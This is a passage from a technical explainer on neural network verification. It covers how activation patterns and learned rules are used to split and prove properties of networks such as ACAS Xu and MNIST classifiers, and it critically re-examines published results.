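With n layers and at most m neurons per layer, this takes at most n + m calls to the verifier, whereas trying every subset of neurons would take exponentially many. The resulting pattern is minimal, but there may be another minimal pattern that more inputs satisfy.

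Starting from (1, −1), the full pattern is "a on, b off, c on, d off". The guarantee still holds when the algorithm frees c and d, because b contributes nothing and c equals 0.5a, but it fails if the algorithm frees either a or b. The final pattern, "a on, b off", contains all inputs with x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. This region is unbounded, but it overlaps the permitted region only at (1, −1).

If the algorithm starts from (1, 0.4) instead, it has to keep c and arrives at the pattern "a on, b on, c on". The two patterns together cover the permitted region, so they complete the proof.

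Two patterns are enough for this example because it is so small. Gopinath and colleagues list 22 input properties for an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. The broadest holds for 3,904 of the 60,000 training images, but ten of the 22 hold for 12 images or fewer, including two that hold for only one.

### Learning patterns with a decision tree

For layer properties, Gopinath and colleagues use a less compute-intensive method that calls the verifier only at the end. They run the network on many inputs, record the on/off states at one layer, and label each record by whether the output has the property. They then fit a decision tree, which divides the records by testing one neuron after another, using tests that make the labels in each group more uniform.

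Every path from the top of the tree to a final group, or leaf, is a decision pattern. The method keeps the patterns whose leaves contain only records with the property, sorts them by support, and passes them to the verifier. If the property is that the network predicts a particular class, the tree can use the classes as labels and produce patterns for every class at once.

The paper illustrates this with five inputs to the example network, using the states at layer 1:

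| Input (x1, x2) | Neuron a | Neuron b | y1 > y2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | True |
| (1, 0) | on | on | True |
| (0, 1) | off | on | False |
| (4, 3) | on | on | False |
| (1, −1) | on | off | True |

The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) have the same on/off states but different labels, so no pattern at this layer can separate them. The method therefore discards their leaf. For the label True, it keeps the pattern "a on, b off", which has a support of two. The relaxation algorithm found the same pattern from (1, −1), but here the verifier has not yet checked it.

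One pattern rarely covers all the inputs that produce a given output, so an engineer can use the union of several patterns as the interface set. Every input ends in exactly one leaf of a tree, so the support of a union of patterns from the same tree is the sum of their supports. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues measured the benefit of combining rules that recognise image features from neuron values in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026). Joining up to ten rules raised recall, the share of images with the feature that satisfy a rule, by 26 percentage points on new MNIST images and by 31 points on lymphoma images. Precision, the share of images satisfying a rule that have the feature, fell by less than one point. Using a union as the interface set requires one sufficiency proof per pattern.

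### When a proof fails

A pattern that fits all the data may still fail verification. In the five-row table, both inputs with b off have the label True, so a tree that tested b first would stop at the pattern "b off". The standard measures of uniformity favour testing b first. But the input (−1, 0) also turns b off, along with every other neuron, so the scores tie at zero and the property fails.

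When the verifier finds such a counterexample, Gopinath and colleagues strengthen the pattern. They add the state of every neuron in the layer that is on for all the sampled inputs satisfying the pattern, or off for all of them. In the example, (0, −1) and (1, −1) both turn a on, so "b off" becomes "a on, b off", which the verifier can prove.

If the stronger pattern also fails, they fix every neuron in the layer to its state on one supporting input. If that fails too, they discard the pattern. They also consider adding counterexamples to the data and learning a new tree, but warn that this may need too many verifier calls.

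Adding shared states never lowers the support, because all the supporting inputs already have those states. But it removes unsampled inputs, some of which may be permitted and have good outputs. Copying all the states from one input can also remove sampled inputs. Each repair makes sufficiency easier to prove but reduces coverage.

### Results on the collision-avoidance network

Gopinath and colleagues applied both kinds of pattern to the ACAS Xu network described earlier, using 384,221 inputs with known advice. The paper's figure of 25 layer patterns is the number of combinations of a layer and a piece of advice. Each combination has between 734 and 3,923 patterns, about 45,000 in total.

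The broadest pattern predicts "clear of conflict" at layer 5 and has a support of 109,417 inputs, or 28 percent of the sample. The patterns for rarer advice are far narrower. At the same layer, 776 patterns for "weak left" divide 3,742 inputs among them, and the largest holds for only 120. An interface set for "weak left" would have to combine hundreds of patterns just to include the sampled inputs.

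A strengthened version of this pattern split the ACAS Xu proof described earlier. The support of 109,417 is for the pattern as learned. The paper doesn't give the support for the strengthened version, which may be considerably narrower.

The researchers also fixed the states of all the neurons up to layer 5 to obtain input properties. Reluplex proved all 3,600 that they tried, taking an average of one minute each. Together, these patterns cover only 5,532 of the 109,417 inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per pattern. Each property is quick to prove, but covering a region of any size would require an enormous number of them.

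Input properties are more useful for explaining what the network does. Each pattern is a list of linear inequalities, so a linear program can fit a box of inputs inside it, with an interval for each measured quantity. Domain experts confirmed some of these boxes as new and valid properties of the network. However, a box cannot extend beyond the supporting inputs. In 16 of the 20 boxes listed in the appendix, the intruder's heading is therefore a single number, and the proof does not cover an intruder on a slightly different heading.

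The proof times come from an older generation of verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that αβ-CROWN placed first among 13 ranked tools, and the competition still includes an ACAS Xu benchmark. Faster verifiers would be able to prove more patterns, but splitting a proof could then save less time.

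### Numeric thresholds

On/off states don't distinguish an activation of 0.01 from an activation of 100. The tool in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) can also compare activations with learned thresholds, which gives rules such as "neuron 2 is at most 5.02 and neuron 4 is above 0.7". Geometrically, such a rule is a box with some sides missing, because it may bound a neuron only from above, only from below, or not at all.

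Thresholds make it possible to prove the running example at layer 1, where neither a single box nor an on/off pattern could. These four rules together meet both conditions:

- a ≥ 0.6 and b ≤ 1.48
- a ≥ 0.68 and b ≤ 1.68
- a ≥ 0.88 and b ≤ 2.18
- a ≥ 1.38 and b ≤ 2.4

Each rule is sufficient because b stays below 2.5a even at the worst corner of the rule's region. Together the rules cover the permitted region because b never exceeds a + 0.8 there. Any vector with b above 1.48 has a above 0.68, so it passes to the second rule, and the later rules continue in the same way. The rules form a staircase under the line b = 2.5a. Learning them from data would require many samples near the edge of the permitted region, because each step has little room for error.

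*Inferring Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) extends this approach to networks whose inputs are graphs of connected items. For a fixed graph structure, its method, GNN-Infer, converts the network into an equivalent feed-forward network and infers properties of that network. It then extends those properties to other graphs containing the structure by observing the original network as it runs, so this last step again depends on data.

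### What Prophecy's "prove" command establishes

Prophecy's "prove" command uses the verifier Marabou to check the rule with the highest support for a chosen class, but the query is narrower than the rule. The tool collects the training inputs that satisfy the rule and computes two min–max boxes, one around the inputs themselves and one around their activations at the cut layer. For each rival class, Marabou then checks whether any input inside the first box has activations inside the second and gets a higher score for the rival than for the chosen class.

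The five-row table gives an example where the rule is false but this query succeeds. The rule "a > 0.5 and b ≤ 4" selects all three True rows and no False row. It does not guarantee the property, because the input (2, 1) produces a = 1 and b = 3, which satisfies the rule but leaves both scores at zero. The supporting inputs are (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Their input box has x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 0, and their activation box has a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. The property holds everywhere in these boxes, so the proof succeeds. The proof establishes a fact about a sampled set like those in the previous section, with an extra restriction on the inputs.

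That extra restriction matters for using the result in a split proof. Unlike sufficiency, the Prophecy result applies only to inputs in the first box, so it doesn't cover a permitted image with one pixel brighter than in any supporting image, even if the image's activations are inside S.

If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the tool tries again with a smaller set. The second attempt fixes the activations to the exact vector of one supporting input, and the third also fixes the input. The paper notes that the third attempt must succeed, so the procedure always ends. But only a proof from the first attempt gives new information. The third attempt confirms a class already known from running the network on that input. The second adds nothing either, because the output of a feed-forward network depends only on the cut-layer vector, and all inputs with the same vector therefore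 get the same class.

By contrast, the 2019 strengthening method fixes on/off states at its last step and leaves the values of the neurons that are on free. A proof at that step still covers infinitely many vectors if at least one neuron is on.

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman demonstrate the command on an MNIST network that ends in dense layers of 32 and 10 neurons, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. A numeric rule for the digit 5, with 4,332 supporting images, passed on the first attempt in 15 seconds. The rule applies to the last dense layer, which has one neuron per digit, so little of the network remains after the cut. It requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 but allows neuron 9 to reach 2,664. If these ten values are the scores for the digits, some vectors that satisfy the rule would be classified as 9, so the rule alone is not sufficient and the proof would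 then depend on the tighter min–max boxes.

The other rule uses on/off states at the layer of 32 neurons and predicts the digit 2. It has 917 supporting images. On the first attempt, Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, leaving those three undecided. The whole process took 20 minutes. This partial result still proves the weaker property that, within the two boxes, the network never outputs a digit above 3.

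For some learned properties, the tool can't express the original claim as a query to the verifier. One example network predicts the noise that an airfoil makes, and its rules identify inputs on which the prediction is within 0.192 of the true value. Nobody knows the true value for every possible input, so the proof query instead checks that the prediction stays within 0.192 of the range of outputs seen on the supporting inputs. A network could satisfy this property and still make predictions that are more than 0.192 from the true value.

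### How unproved patterns fare on new data

Some applications can tolerate a pattern that is occasionally wrong. Gopinath and colleagues tested this in 2019 on a more accurate MNIST network with eight hidden layers. When an image satisfies a pattern at an intermediate layer, the program returns the digit the pattern predicts and skips the remaining layers. The researchers kept the patterns whose accuracy on 5,000 validation images was above a threshold. Proving the patterns instead would have guaranteed that the shortcut never changed the network's answer.

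The patterns came from a layer of 4,608 neurons about a third of the way through the network. With a threshold of 98 percent, the program ran in 22 percent less time, and its accuracy on held-out images fell from 0.9943 to 0.9903. That loss is small for the time saved, but it raised the error rate from 0.57 to 0.97 percent, an increase of about 70 percent. A split proof that treated these patterns as sufficient would have missed those errors.

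The amount of data behind a rule seems to matter a great deal. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) learned rules that predict features of an image, such as whether a digit contains a circle, and kept only those with 100 percent precision on the training data. On new images, the rules averaged 99.6 percent precision for MNIST and 99.4 percent for lymphoma. In the experiments they set out to replicate, rules that also had 100 percent precision in training averaged 77 percent on new airport runway images and 74 percent on new road scenes.

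Those earlier datasets had 450 and 4,000 images, compared with 70,000 for MNIST. One runway rule had only five supporting images, and its precision on new data was zero. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so dataset size may not explain the whole gap. The lymphoma result is probably inflated, because the researchers kept only image patches that a network had classified with more than 95 percent confidence.

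Rules that predict whether the network is right or wrong are also hard to learn because an accurate network provides few examples of errors. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, used Prophecy to predict mistakes on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The rules caught 4.9 percent of the network's errors. When the researchers balanced the training data between right and wrong answers, the rules caught 74 percent, but nearly half of the alarms were false.

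Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman ran a similar test on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They chose 400 images of cars and trucks that CLIP labelled correctly and 97 that it labelled wrongly, and recorded 263,168 activations from one layer for each image. The best rule for correct answers had 277 supporting images, and the best rule for wrong answers had 21. Both had 100 percent precision in training. On test images, precision fell to 67 percent for the first rule and 36 percent for the second.

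These rules do about as well as guessing, although the paper describes them as having potential. The reported percentages imply that the test set had 100 correctly labelled images and 49 wrongly labelled ones. Picking images at random would therefore give 67 percent precision for correct answers and 33 percent for wrong ones. The second rule's 36 percent is four images out of eleven.

The perfect training scores are unsurprising because, with so many possible rules, some will separate the training images well by chance. The same percentages imply 348 training images, so each of the 263,168 neurons has up to 347 places to put a threshold, which gives the tree about 91 million options for a single split.

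## Using the on/off states shared by most inputs of a class

Fitting a decision tree involves choosing among so many possible rules that some will fit the training data by chance. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes a method with almost no choice of rules. For each class, it counts how often each neuron is on and keeps every neuron that is nearly always in the same state. The resulting neural activation pattern (NAP) is a decision pattern that can fix hundreds of neurons across all the hidden layers.

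A NAP constrains several layers at once, so it is not an interface set at a single cut layer, but the same two conditions apply. Coverage means that every permitted input follows the pattern, and sufficiency means that every input that follows the pattern gets the intended class.

Geng and colleagues wanted an alternative to the usual robustness proof, which covers all images that differ from a reference image by at most ε in every pixel (a "ball" of radius ε). In their MNIST example, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, the training image closest to one handwritten 1 in the test set differs from it by 0.53 in some pixel. But changing that training image by at most 0.2 per pixel can make the network classify it as an 8, so no provable ball around it can reach the test image. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that balls of radius 0.2 contain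 no MNIST test images. An alternative can easily cover more, because a single pixel that differs by more than 0.2 puts an image outside such a ball.

Another remedy is to replace the ball with a neighbourhood whose width can differ by direction. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, search for the largest such neighbourhood that can be proved robust.

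### Counting each neuron separately

Take the training inputs with a given label and let p be the share of them that turn a neuron on. For a threshold δ above 0.5, the mining rule is:

- mark the neuron on if p ≥ δ
- mark it off if p ≤ 1 − δ
- otherwise leave it free

In the running example, suppose the class consists of the four corner inputs. All four turn a and c on and d off, but only three turn b on. With δ = 1, the pattern is "a on, c on, d off". With δ = 0.75, it also includes "b on", which excludes the corner (1, −1). The paper calls lowering δ "relaxing" the pattern, although a lower δ fixes more neurons and fewer inputs satisfy the pattern.

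The paper defines a δ-relaxed pattern as one that at least a fraction δ of the class follows in full, as do Geng and colleagues' conference slides. But the mining rule applies δ to each neuron separately, and different inputs can deviate from the pattern at different neurons. If a pattern fixes m neurons, the rule only guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − m(1 − δ) of the training inputs follows all of them.

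For MNIST this guarantee is empty. At δ = 0.99, the pattern for digit 0 fixes 751 of the 1,024 neurons in a network with four layers of 256, so the formula gives a negative number. If every fixed neuron had exceptions in exactly 1 percent of images, independently of the others, only about 0.05 percent of zeros would follow the whole pattern. The actual share is far higher, presumably because many neurons have fewer exceptions and the same unusual images cause many of them. It is still well below 99 percent:

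| δ | Test images of 0 that follow the pattern (of 980) | Share | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 98.7% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 79.1% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 38.4% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 11.3% | 0 |

Across all ten digits, 97 percent of test images follow their own digit's pattern at δ = 1.00, 78 percent at 0.99, 29 percent at 0.95 and 8 percent at 0.90.

### Three properties to prove

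Geng and colleagues use the verifier Marabou to check three properties:

- Non-ambiguity: no input follows the patterns of two different classes.
- NAP robustness: every input that follows a class's pattern gets that class.
- NAP-augmented robustness: every input that follows the pattern and also lies within a given ball gets that class.

NAP robustness is the sufficiency condition. If it holds for two classes, non-ambiguity also holds for them, because the network assigns each input only one class. The converse is false, since two patterns can be disjoint while one contains misclassified inputs. Non-ambiguity is immediate when a neuron is on in one pattern and off in the other, but otherwise it needs a proof.

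Fixing neurons also makes verification easier, because the verifier no longer has to consider both states of those neurons. In the digit 0 example, only 273 of the 1,024 neurons remain undecided. This helps explain why Marabou could finish a proof over every possible image that follows a pattern, even though it had timed out on several classes for a single ball of radius 0.2.

On MNIST, non-ambiguity fails at δ = 1.00, because Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits. At δ = 0.99, they proved non-ambiguity for all pairs.

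### What the MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures measure

The main MNIST result is a proof that the network classifies as 1 every image that follows digit 1's pattern at δ = 0.99, with pixel values anywhere from 0 to 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 follow this pattern, and the paper's figure of "84% of the data on MNIST" comes from this share. It is the highest share of the ten digits, and the lowest is 71 percent, for digit 8. Digit 1 is the only digit for which the paper gives a proof from the pattern alone. The proof does not apply to images that break the pattern, despite the slides' claim that the pattern "can verify the whole input space".

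For digit 9, the pattern at δ = 0.99 is not sufficient to guarantee the correct classification on the four-layer network. Within a ball of radius 0.3 around an image of a 9, Marabou found an input that follows the pattern but is classified as a 4. This input also refutes NAP robustness, because it is still a counterexample when the query is not restricted to the ball.

That query was one of a set of augmented proofs on seven MNIST images, six for the four-layer network and one for a network with six layers of 256 neurons. With δ = 0.99, all seven passed at radius 0.05, the largest in the 2021 verification competition, and six passed at 0.3. Geng and colleagues write that these inputs "can be proven to be robust", which is misleading because they chose inputs whose surrounding balls were already known to contain a misclassified image. Adding a pattern excludes that image from the proof but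 leaves the network just as easy to fool. The result is useful in practice only if something rejects images that break the pattern.

For CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. No pattern exists at δ = 1.00, presumably because no neuron is in the same state for every training image of a class. The tenfold figure refers to increasing the radius from 0.012 to 0.12. At the larger radius, three of seven images passed with δ = 0.90. As in the competition's setup, the proofs rule out only one wrong class per image, the next in the dataset's numbering.

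The paper also describes the larger ball as 10³⁰⁷² times bigger, since it is ten times wider in each of 3,072 dimensions. However, the proof covers only the part of the ball that follows the pattern, and the paper doesn't estimate how large that part is or how many CIFAR-10 images follow the patterns. At the same δ on MNIST, only 8 percent of test images did. The paper doesn't report whether the three reference images follow their patterns either. If no image in a ball did, the property would be true there regardless of how the network classified the images in it.

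### Dropping neurons while the proof survives

Many of the fixed neurons are unnecessary, so the 2024 paper looks for a minimal pattern, one that would no longer be sufficient if any neuron were freed. The search relies on the fact that fixing more neurons never breaks a proof, so when a proof fails, freeing more neurons can't repair it.

The exhaustive method, Coarsen, starts from the mined pattern and stops if that pattern fails verification. Otherwise it frees one neuron at a time, calls the verifier, and restores the neuron if the proof fails. One pass is enough, because if freeing a neuron broke the proof early on, it would also break it at the end, when the pattern fixes even fewer neurons. The number of calls is at most about the number of neurons. Gopinath and colleagues relaxed the pattern of a single input in a similar way, but Coarsen starts from a whole class and does not free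 entire layers at once.

The result can depend on the order in which the neurons are tested. Suppose the starting pattern is "a on, b off, c on, d off", which the input (1, −1) produces. The order a, b, c, d gives "c on", which every input in the permitted region matches. The reverse order gives "a on, b off", the narrow pattern that Gopinath and colleagues' method also reaches from this input. Both patterns are minimal, so minimality does not ensure good coverage. An appendix describes another method, Refine, which finds a pattern with the fewest neurons by trying smaller patterns first, but it can need 2ⁿ − 1 calls for n neurons.

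The theorem for Coarsen assumes the verifier always gives an answer. In the experiments, each call had a five-minute limit, and Coarsen kept the neuron if time ran out. The final pattern is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

StochCoarsen is meant to reduce the number of verifier calls by freeing many neurons at once. In each round it keeps each remaining neuron with probability θ and frees the rest. If the verifier proves the smaller pattern, the search continues from there; otherwise, StochCoarsen draws again. If some minimal pattern has s neurons, a draw keeps all of them with probability θˢ, so choosing θ = e^(−1/s) gives a success rate of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent. The paper derives an upper bound of roughly e·s·ln n + s + 1 on the expected number of calls.

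This bound is useful only when s is small compared with n. With s = 10 and n = 751, it gives about 190 calls. With s = 480, the size that Coarsen reached for digit 0, it gives about 9,100, far more than the 751 calls Coarsen made. At that setting, each draw would free only one or two neurons. In the experiments, StochCoarsen made 33 calls for digit 0 but stopped at 532 neurons rather than 480.

OptAdvPrune doesn't run the verifier until the end. It first runs standard attacks on training inputs to generate misclassified inputs, then keeps each neuron in the mined pattern whose state on at least one of them differs from the pattern. A sufficient pattern must exclude every misclassified input, so for each one it must include at least one neuron whose state differs.

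In the running example, suppose the mined pattern is "a on, c on, d off". The input (2, 1) makes the scores tie and conflicts with the pattern only at c, so OptAdvPrune reduces the pattern to "c on". If the attack finds (0, 1) instead, the method keeps all three states, because that input conflicts at a, c and d. The verifier then checks the result. If the proof fails, the method can generate more misclassified inputs and try again.

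OptAdvPrune can miss neurons that a minimal pattern needs, even though the paper describes the set it finds as an upper bound on the neurons any such pattern needs. In the paper's results for one class in a breast cancer dataset, OptAdvPrune kept 61 neurons but missed six of the 31 in Coarsen's pattern. The method uses only the misclassified inputs that the attacks find, so it can miss neurons that matter for other misclassified inputs.

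### How much coverage the smaller patterns gain

The breast cancer network has four layers of 32 neurons, and the MNIST network is the four-layer one from the earlier study. The mined patterns use δ = 0.95 for breast cancer and 0.99 for MNIST. The table gives the results for label 0 in each dataset. "Covered" is the share of that label's test inputs that follow the pattern.

| Method | Cancer: neurons | Cancer: verifier calls | Cancer: covered | MNIST: neurons | MNIST: verifier calls | MNIST: covered |
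|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.4% | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.3% | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.3% | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.4% | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

These gains are large, and StochCoarsen achieves most of them with little computation. For digit 1, Coarsen's pattern covers 98.6 percent of test images, while the earlier pattern at δ = 1.00 covered 99 percent but failed verification. So choosing neurons by whether the proof depends on them works much better than choosing them by frequency alone.

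Some of the figures are unreliable. Coverage of the mined pattern for digit 1 is 70.1 percent in the 2024 paper but 84 percent in the 2023 paper at the same δ, with no explanation for the difference. For six of the seven digits covered only in the 2024 paper's appendix, the pattern sizes, call counts and Coarsen coverage are exact copies of those for digits 0, 1 and 4. One of the copied entries lists a smaller pattern for digit 9. If the mined pattern for that digit is the same as in 2023, it has a known counterexample, so no smaller pattern could be enough for a proof on its own.

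The paper also estimates the volume of the regions. Starting from a training input near the middle, it measures how far each pixel can change before the image stops matching the pattern, then multiplies the widths of these ranges. By this estimate, Coarsen enlarges the digit 0 region by a factor of 10⁸. Because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, this is an average increase of about 2.4 percent in the width allowed for each pixel. The gain in test coverage is easier to interpret.

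The results are easier to see for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which has few enough inputs to plot. For a head-on encounter in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict", Geng and colleagues measured how much of the region with the advice "weak left" they could verify. Balls around three reference points covered 4.23 percent of the region. A single pattern learned from the same three points covered 10.61 percent, and a pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36 percent. Freeing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43 percent.

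More than two thirds of the region is therefore still outside the pattern. This fits the earlier finding that a decision tree needed 776 patterns at one layer for the same advice. The version Geng and colleagues published in 2025 instead reports a rise from 21.37 to 54.43 percent "of the total area", which also leaves a large part unproved.

### Patterns for VGG-19 and later work

Geng and colleagues could not verify any patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied. They used OptAdvPrune to estimate patterns for five ImageNet classes, and these hold for between 23 and 41 percent of the test images in each class. For the class "confectionery", coverage reportedly fell from 33.84 to 23.07 percent after the method dropped neurons. This can't be right if both patterns come from the same setup, because every image that follows the full pattern also follows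 the part that remains after neurons are dropped.

The paper offers two other kinds of evidence for these patterns. When the researchers masked all the neurons outside a pattern, heat maps of the image regions that influence the prediction barely changed. They also attacked images that followed a pattern, generating 100 misclassified versions of each, and every version broke the pattern. This is encouraging, but the attacks were not designed to preserve the pattern, and OptAdvPrune had selected neurons using the same kinds of attack. A verifier, or an attacker who knew the pattern, would search specifically for misclassified images that follow it.

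Later work could make the verifier calls faster. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) extends Marabou to record on/off combinations it finds impossible in one query, which can speed up related queries. A combination that is impossible under loose constraints remains impossible under tighter ones, so this suits a search that adds neurons to a pattern. Coarsen removes neurons, which loosens the query and may make some of the recorded combinations possible again.

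Other researchers aim to explain networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) turns neuron activity into readable rules for each class. In a text classifier, it links a neuron used in rules for sadness to the word "lost" appearing after the subject of a sentence. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification to find circuits with provable guarantees, where a circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a behaviour.

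### Whether a pattern can specify the network it came from

Geng and colleagues present NAPs as a new kind of specification, a precise statement of what a network is supposed to do. They write that the verified pattern for digit 1 is "to some extent" a "reasonable machine-checkable definition" of that digit in MNIST. Another version of the paper uses "candidate" instead of "reasonable".

The argument for using activation patterns is that a network that has learned to recognize digits may already contain a usable definition of a handwritten 1, even though nobody can write one down. The test results give this some support. At δ = 0.99, 7,839 MNIST test images follow one of the ten patterns, and the pattern's digit matches the label for all but 24 of them (99.7 percent).

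Marabou proves that the hidden neurons determine the same network's output, but that agreement with the labels is only an observation. The labels affect only which images the researchers count when they build the pattern. If someone swapped the labels of the 1s and 7s before training, the network would learn the swapped labels, and the same method could produce a verified "definition of digit 1" that fits images of 7s. Proving that a NAP is sufficient for the network's answer therefore does not show that the answer is right.

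The 2023 paper illustrates the difference with a test image that is labeled 7 but follows the verified pattern for digit 1, and the network classifies it as a 1. The paper's count for digit 1 at δ = 0.99 includes no such image, so the example may come from a different pattern or network. An appendix shows two or three similar images for most digits. Geng and colleagues argue that many of these labels are wrong and that a person would agree with the network. They may well be right, but they had to look at the images to decide, so they were judging the pattern by a standard outside the network.

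The way they treat counterexamples raises the same problem. When an input follows the pattern but gets the wrong class, they count it as a genuine failure of the network if it looks like a proper image, and use it to refine the pattern if it is "garbage". This makes sense when searching for an interface set, where a failed proof often means the set is too big. It is harder to justify for a specification, because adjusting the requirement to fit the network can hide a fault. The proof can also succeed when the pattern admits garbage images, as long as the network gives them the intended class, but a definition of the digit 1 should exclude those images.

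*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that most attempts to specify correctness depend on the data manifold, the distribution of inputs the network will receive in use. A NAP approximates part of that distribution using the network's own neurons. Whether the approximation is good again depends on the data.

A NAP could still be useful in a split proof, where the output requirement comes from elsewhere and the pattern only has to connect it to the permitted inputs. The proof would still have to show that all permitted inputs match the pattern, which Geng and colleagues do not prove. For handwritten digits in general, they can only count matching test images, and 176 of the 1,135 images of a 1 do not match the verified pattern from 2023.

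A pattern covers a ball around an image if every image in the ball follows the pattern. This is false in all seven MNIST cases. Each ball contains a known misclassified image, but the augmented proof shows that every image in the ball that follows the pattern is classified correctly, so the misclassified image cannot follow the pattern.

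## Proving that every permitted input lands in the set

Sampling can disprove coverage by finding a permitted input that lands outside S, but it can't prove coverage on its own, however many inputs land inside. When X has a formal description, the network's weights can supply the missing information. Sometimes a few well-chosen samples and a short calculation from the weights are enough for a proof. In most cases, a verifier has to check the guessed set S and often correct it.

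### When samples are enough

Suppose X is a polytope, which is a bounded region with flat sides, and the first part of the network g is affine on X, meaning linear apart from an added constant. Every point x in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners v₁, …, vₖ:

x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and the λᵢ add up to 1

An affine function preserves weighted averages, so

g(x) = λ₁g(v₁) + … + λₖg(vₖ)

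Every reachable vector therefore lies in the convex hull of the corners' images. Every vector in that hull is also reachable, because applying the same weights to the corners gives an input that produces it, so the hull is exactly g(X).

The running example meets this condition at layer 1, so any convex set that contains the images of the region's four corners also contains the image of every other point in the region. The slanted set in the first section is one such set.

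The sampled boxes in the earlier sections missed (0.6, 1.4), the image of the corner (1, 0.4), and more data would not necessarily have helped. A million inputs drawn at random from inside the region would produce a hull that comes very close to that point but still excludes it.

To use this argument, an engineer must first show that g is affine on X. A ReLU neuron is affine on X if its input sum never changes sign there. When X is a box, the engineer can compute the smallest and largest values of a first-layer sum from the weights by setting each input to whichever end of its interval makes the sum smaller or larger. If no first-layer sum changes sign, the second-layer sums are affine too, and the same check applies to them.

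There can also be too many corners to check. The ACAS Xu properties restrict five quantities, so a box of inputs has 32 corners, but a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴. The engineer can then write g(X) as a zonotope instead, because the affine image of a box is a zonotope with one direction vector per input.

### What changes when a neuron switches

Two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) from a single input x between −1 and 1. The endpoints map to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the hull of these two vectors is the line segment between them, on which the coordinates add to 1. The input 0 maps to (0, 0), which is not on the segment. The reachable set is an L shape made of the segments from the origin to (0, 1) and (1, 0).

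A box around the endpoints' images contains the L, and this method always works at the first layer. Each first-layer neuron's output never falls when its sum rises, and the sum reaches its minimum and maximum at corners of X, so the box around the corner images is the tightest box that covers g(X). This guarantee does not extend to the second layer. For example, a second-layer neuron that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which is 1 at both endpoints and 0 in the middle, so the box around the endpoint values contains only 1 and misses the smaller values.

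Adding the input 0 to the sample fixes both examples, because the neurons switch at 0 and g is affine on either side of it. More generally, the switching boundaries divide X into smaller polytopes on which g is affine, and the corners of these pieces determine g(X). So a finite sample that proves coverage always exists. Finding it means locating every place where a neuron switches, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

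### Samples with a margin

A cruder argument works even with switching. Suppose every permitted input lies within distance r of some sampled input, and no cut-layer neuron can change by more than L per unit of distance. Then every reachable activation is within L·r of a recorded one, so the sampled box with a margin of δ = L·r covers g(X). A valid L can be computed from the weights.

In the running example, let the distance between two inputs be the larger of the differences in x1 and x2. Both a and b can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Every permitted input is within 0.5 of one of the inputs (1, −1), (2, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 0), so a margin of 1 is enough. Adding this margin expands the sampled box to a between 0 and 4 and b between 0 and 3. The expanded box provably covers the region, but it is far too large to be sufficient.

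A finer grid would shrink the margin, but it is feasible only for networks with a few inputs. With 784 pixels, even two sampled values per pixel would require 2⁷⁸⁴ images. Margins chosen by experience, such as the 10 percent that Henzinger and colleagues added for traffic signs, are not based on such a bound on the network, so they do not guarantee that the set covers every permitted input.

### Putting the question to a verifier

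For a box at a layer of d neurons, coverage holds if the verifier proves 2d bounds on g, two for each neuron. No permitted input may put the neuron above its upper limit, and none may put it below its lower limit. A decision pattern needs one proof per constrained neuron, and a set with slanted sides needs one per inequality.

If the sampled box's lower limit on a is 1, an exact verifier could return the input (1, 0.4) as a counterexample, because a is 0.6 there. The same input violates the limit b − a ≤ 0.4, which came from four recorded pairs, because it gives b − a = 0.8.

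Every valid interface set must contain the vector from such a counterexample, so a program can add it to the sample, fit the shape again and rerun the check. A counterexample can also rule out a family of shapes. Any box that contains both (0.6, 1.4) and the recorded vector (2, 2) must also contain (0.6, 2), where c and d are both zero and the scores tie. After this counterexample, the program can stop trying boxes at layer 1 and try another shape or another cut.

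Clustering gives a tighter fit, but the resulting union of sets makes coverage harder to prove. A verifier can check sufficiency one box at a time, but a counterexample to coverage must lie outside all k boxes at once. A point can lie outside each box by violating any of its 2d bounds, so a direct encoding has up to (2d)ᵏ combinations.

Patterns from a single decision tree avoid this difficulty. Every input ends in exactly one leaf, so an input outside the kept leaves must be in a discarded one. The verifier can check each discarded leaf separately and prove that no permitted input reaches it. This would still take thousands of queries for the ACAS Xu trees. It also stops working once someone strengthens the kept patterns, because some inputs then match no leaf's pattern.

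### The split collision-avoidance proofs

Gopinath and colleagues tried to prove three ACAS Xu properties with the same layer 5 pattern, including the one whose seven-minute proof appears in the first section. All three properties require the advice "clear of conflict".

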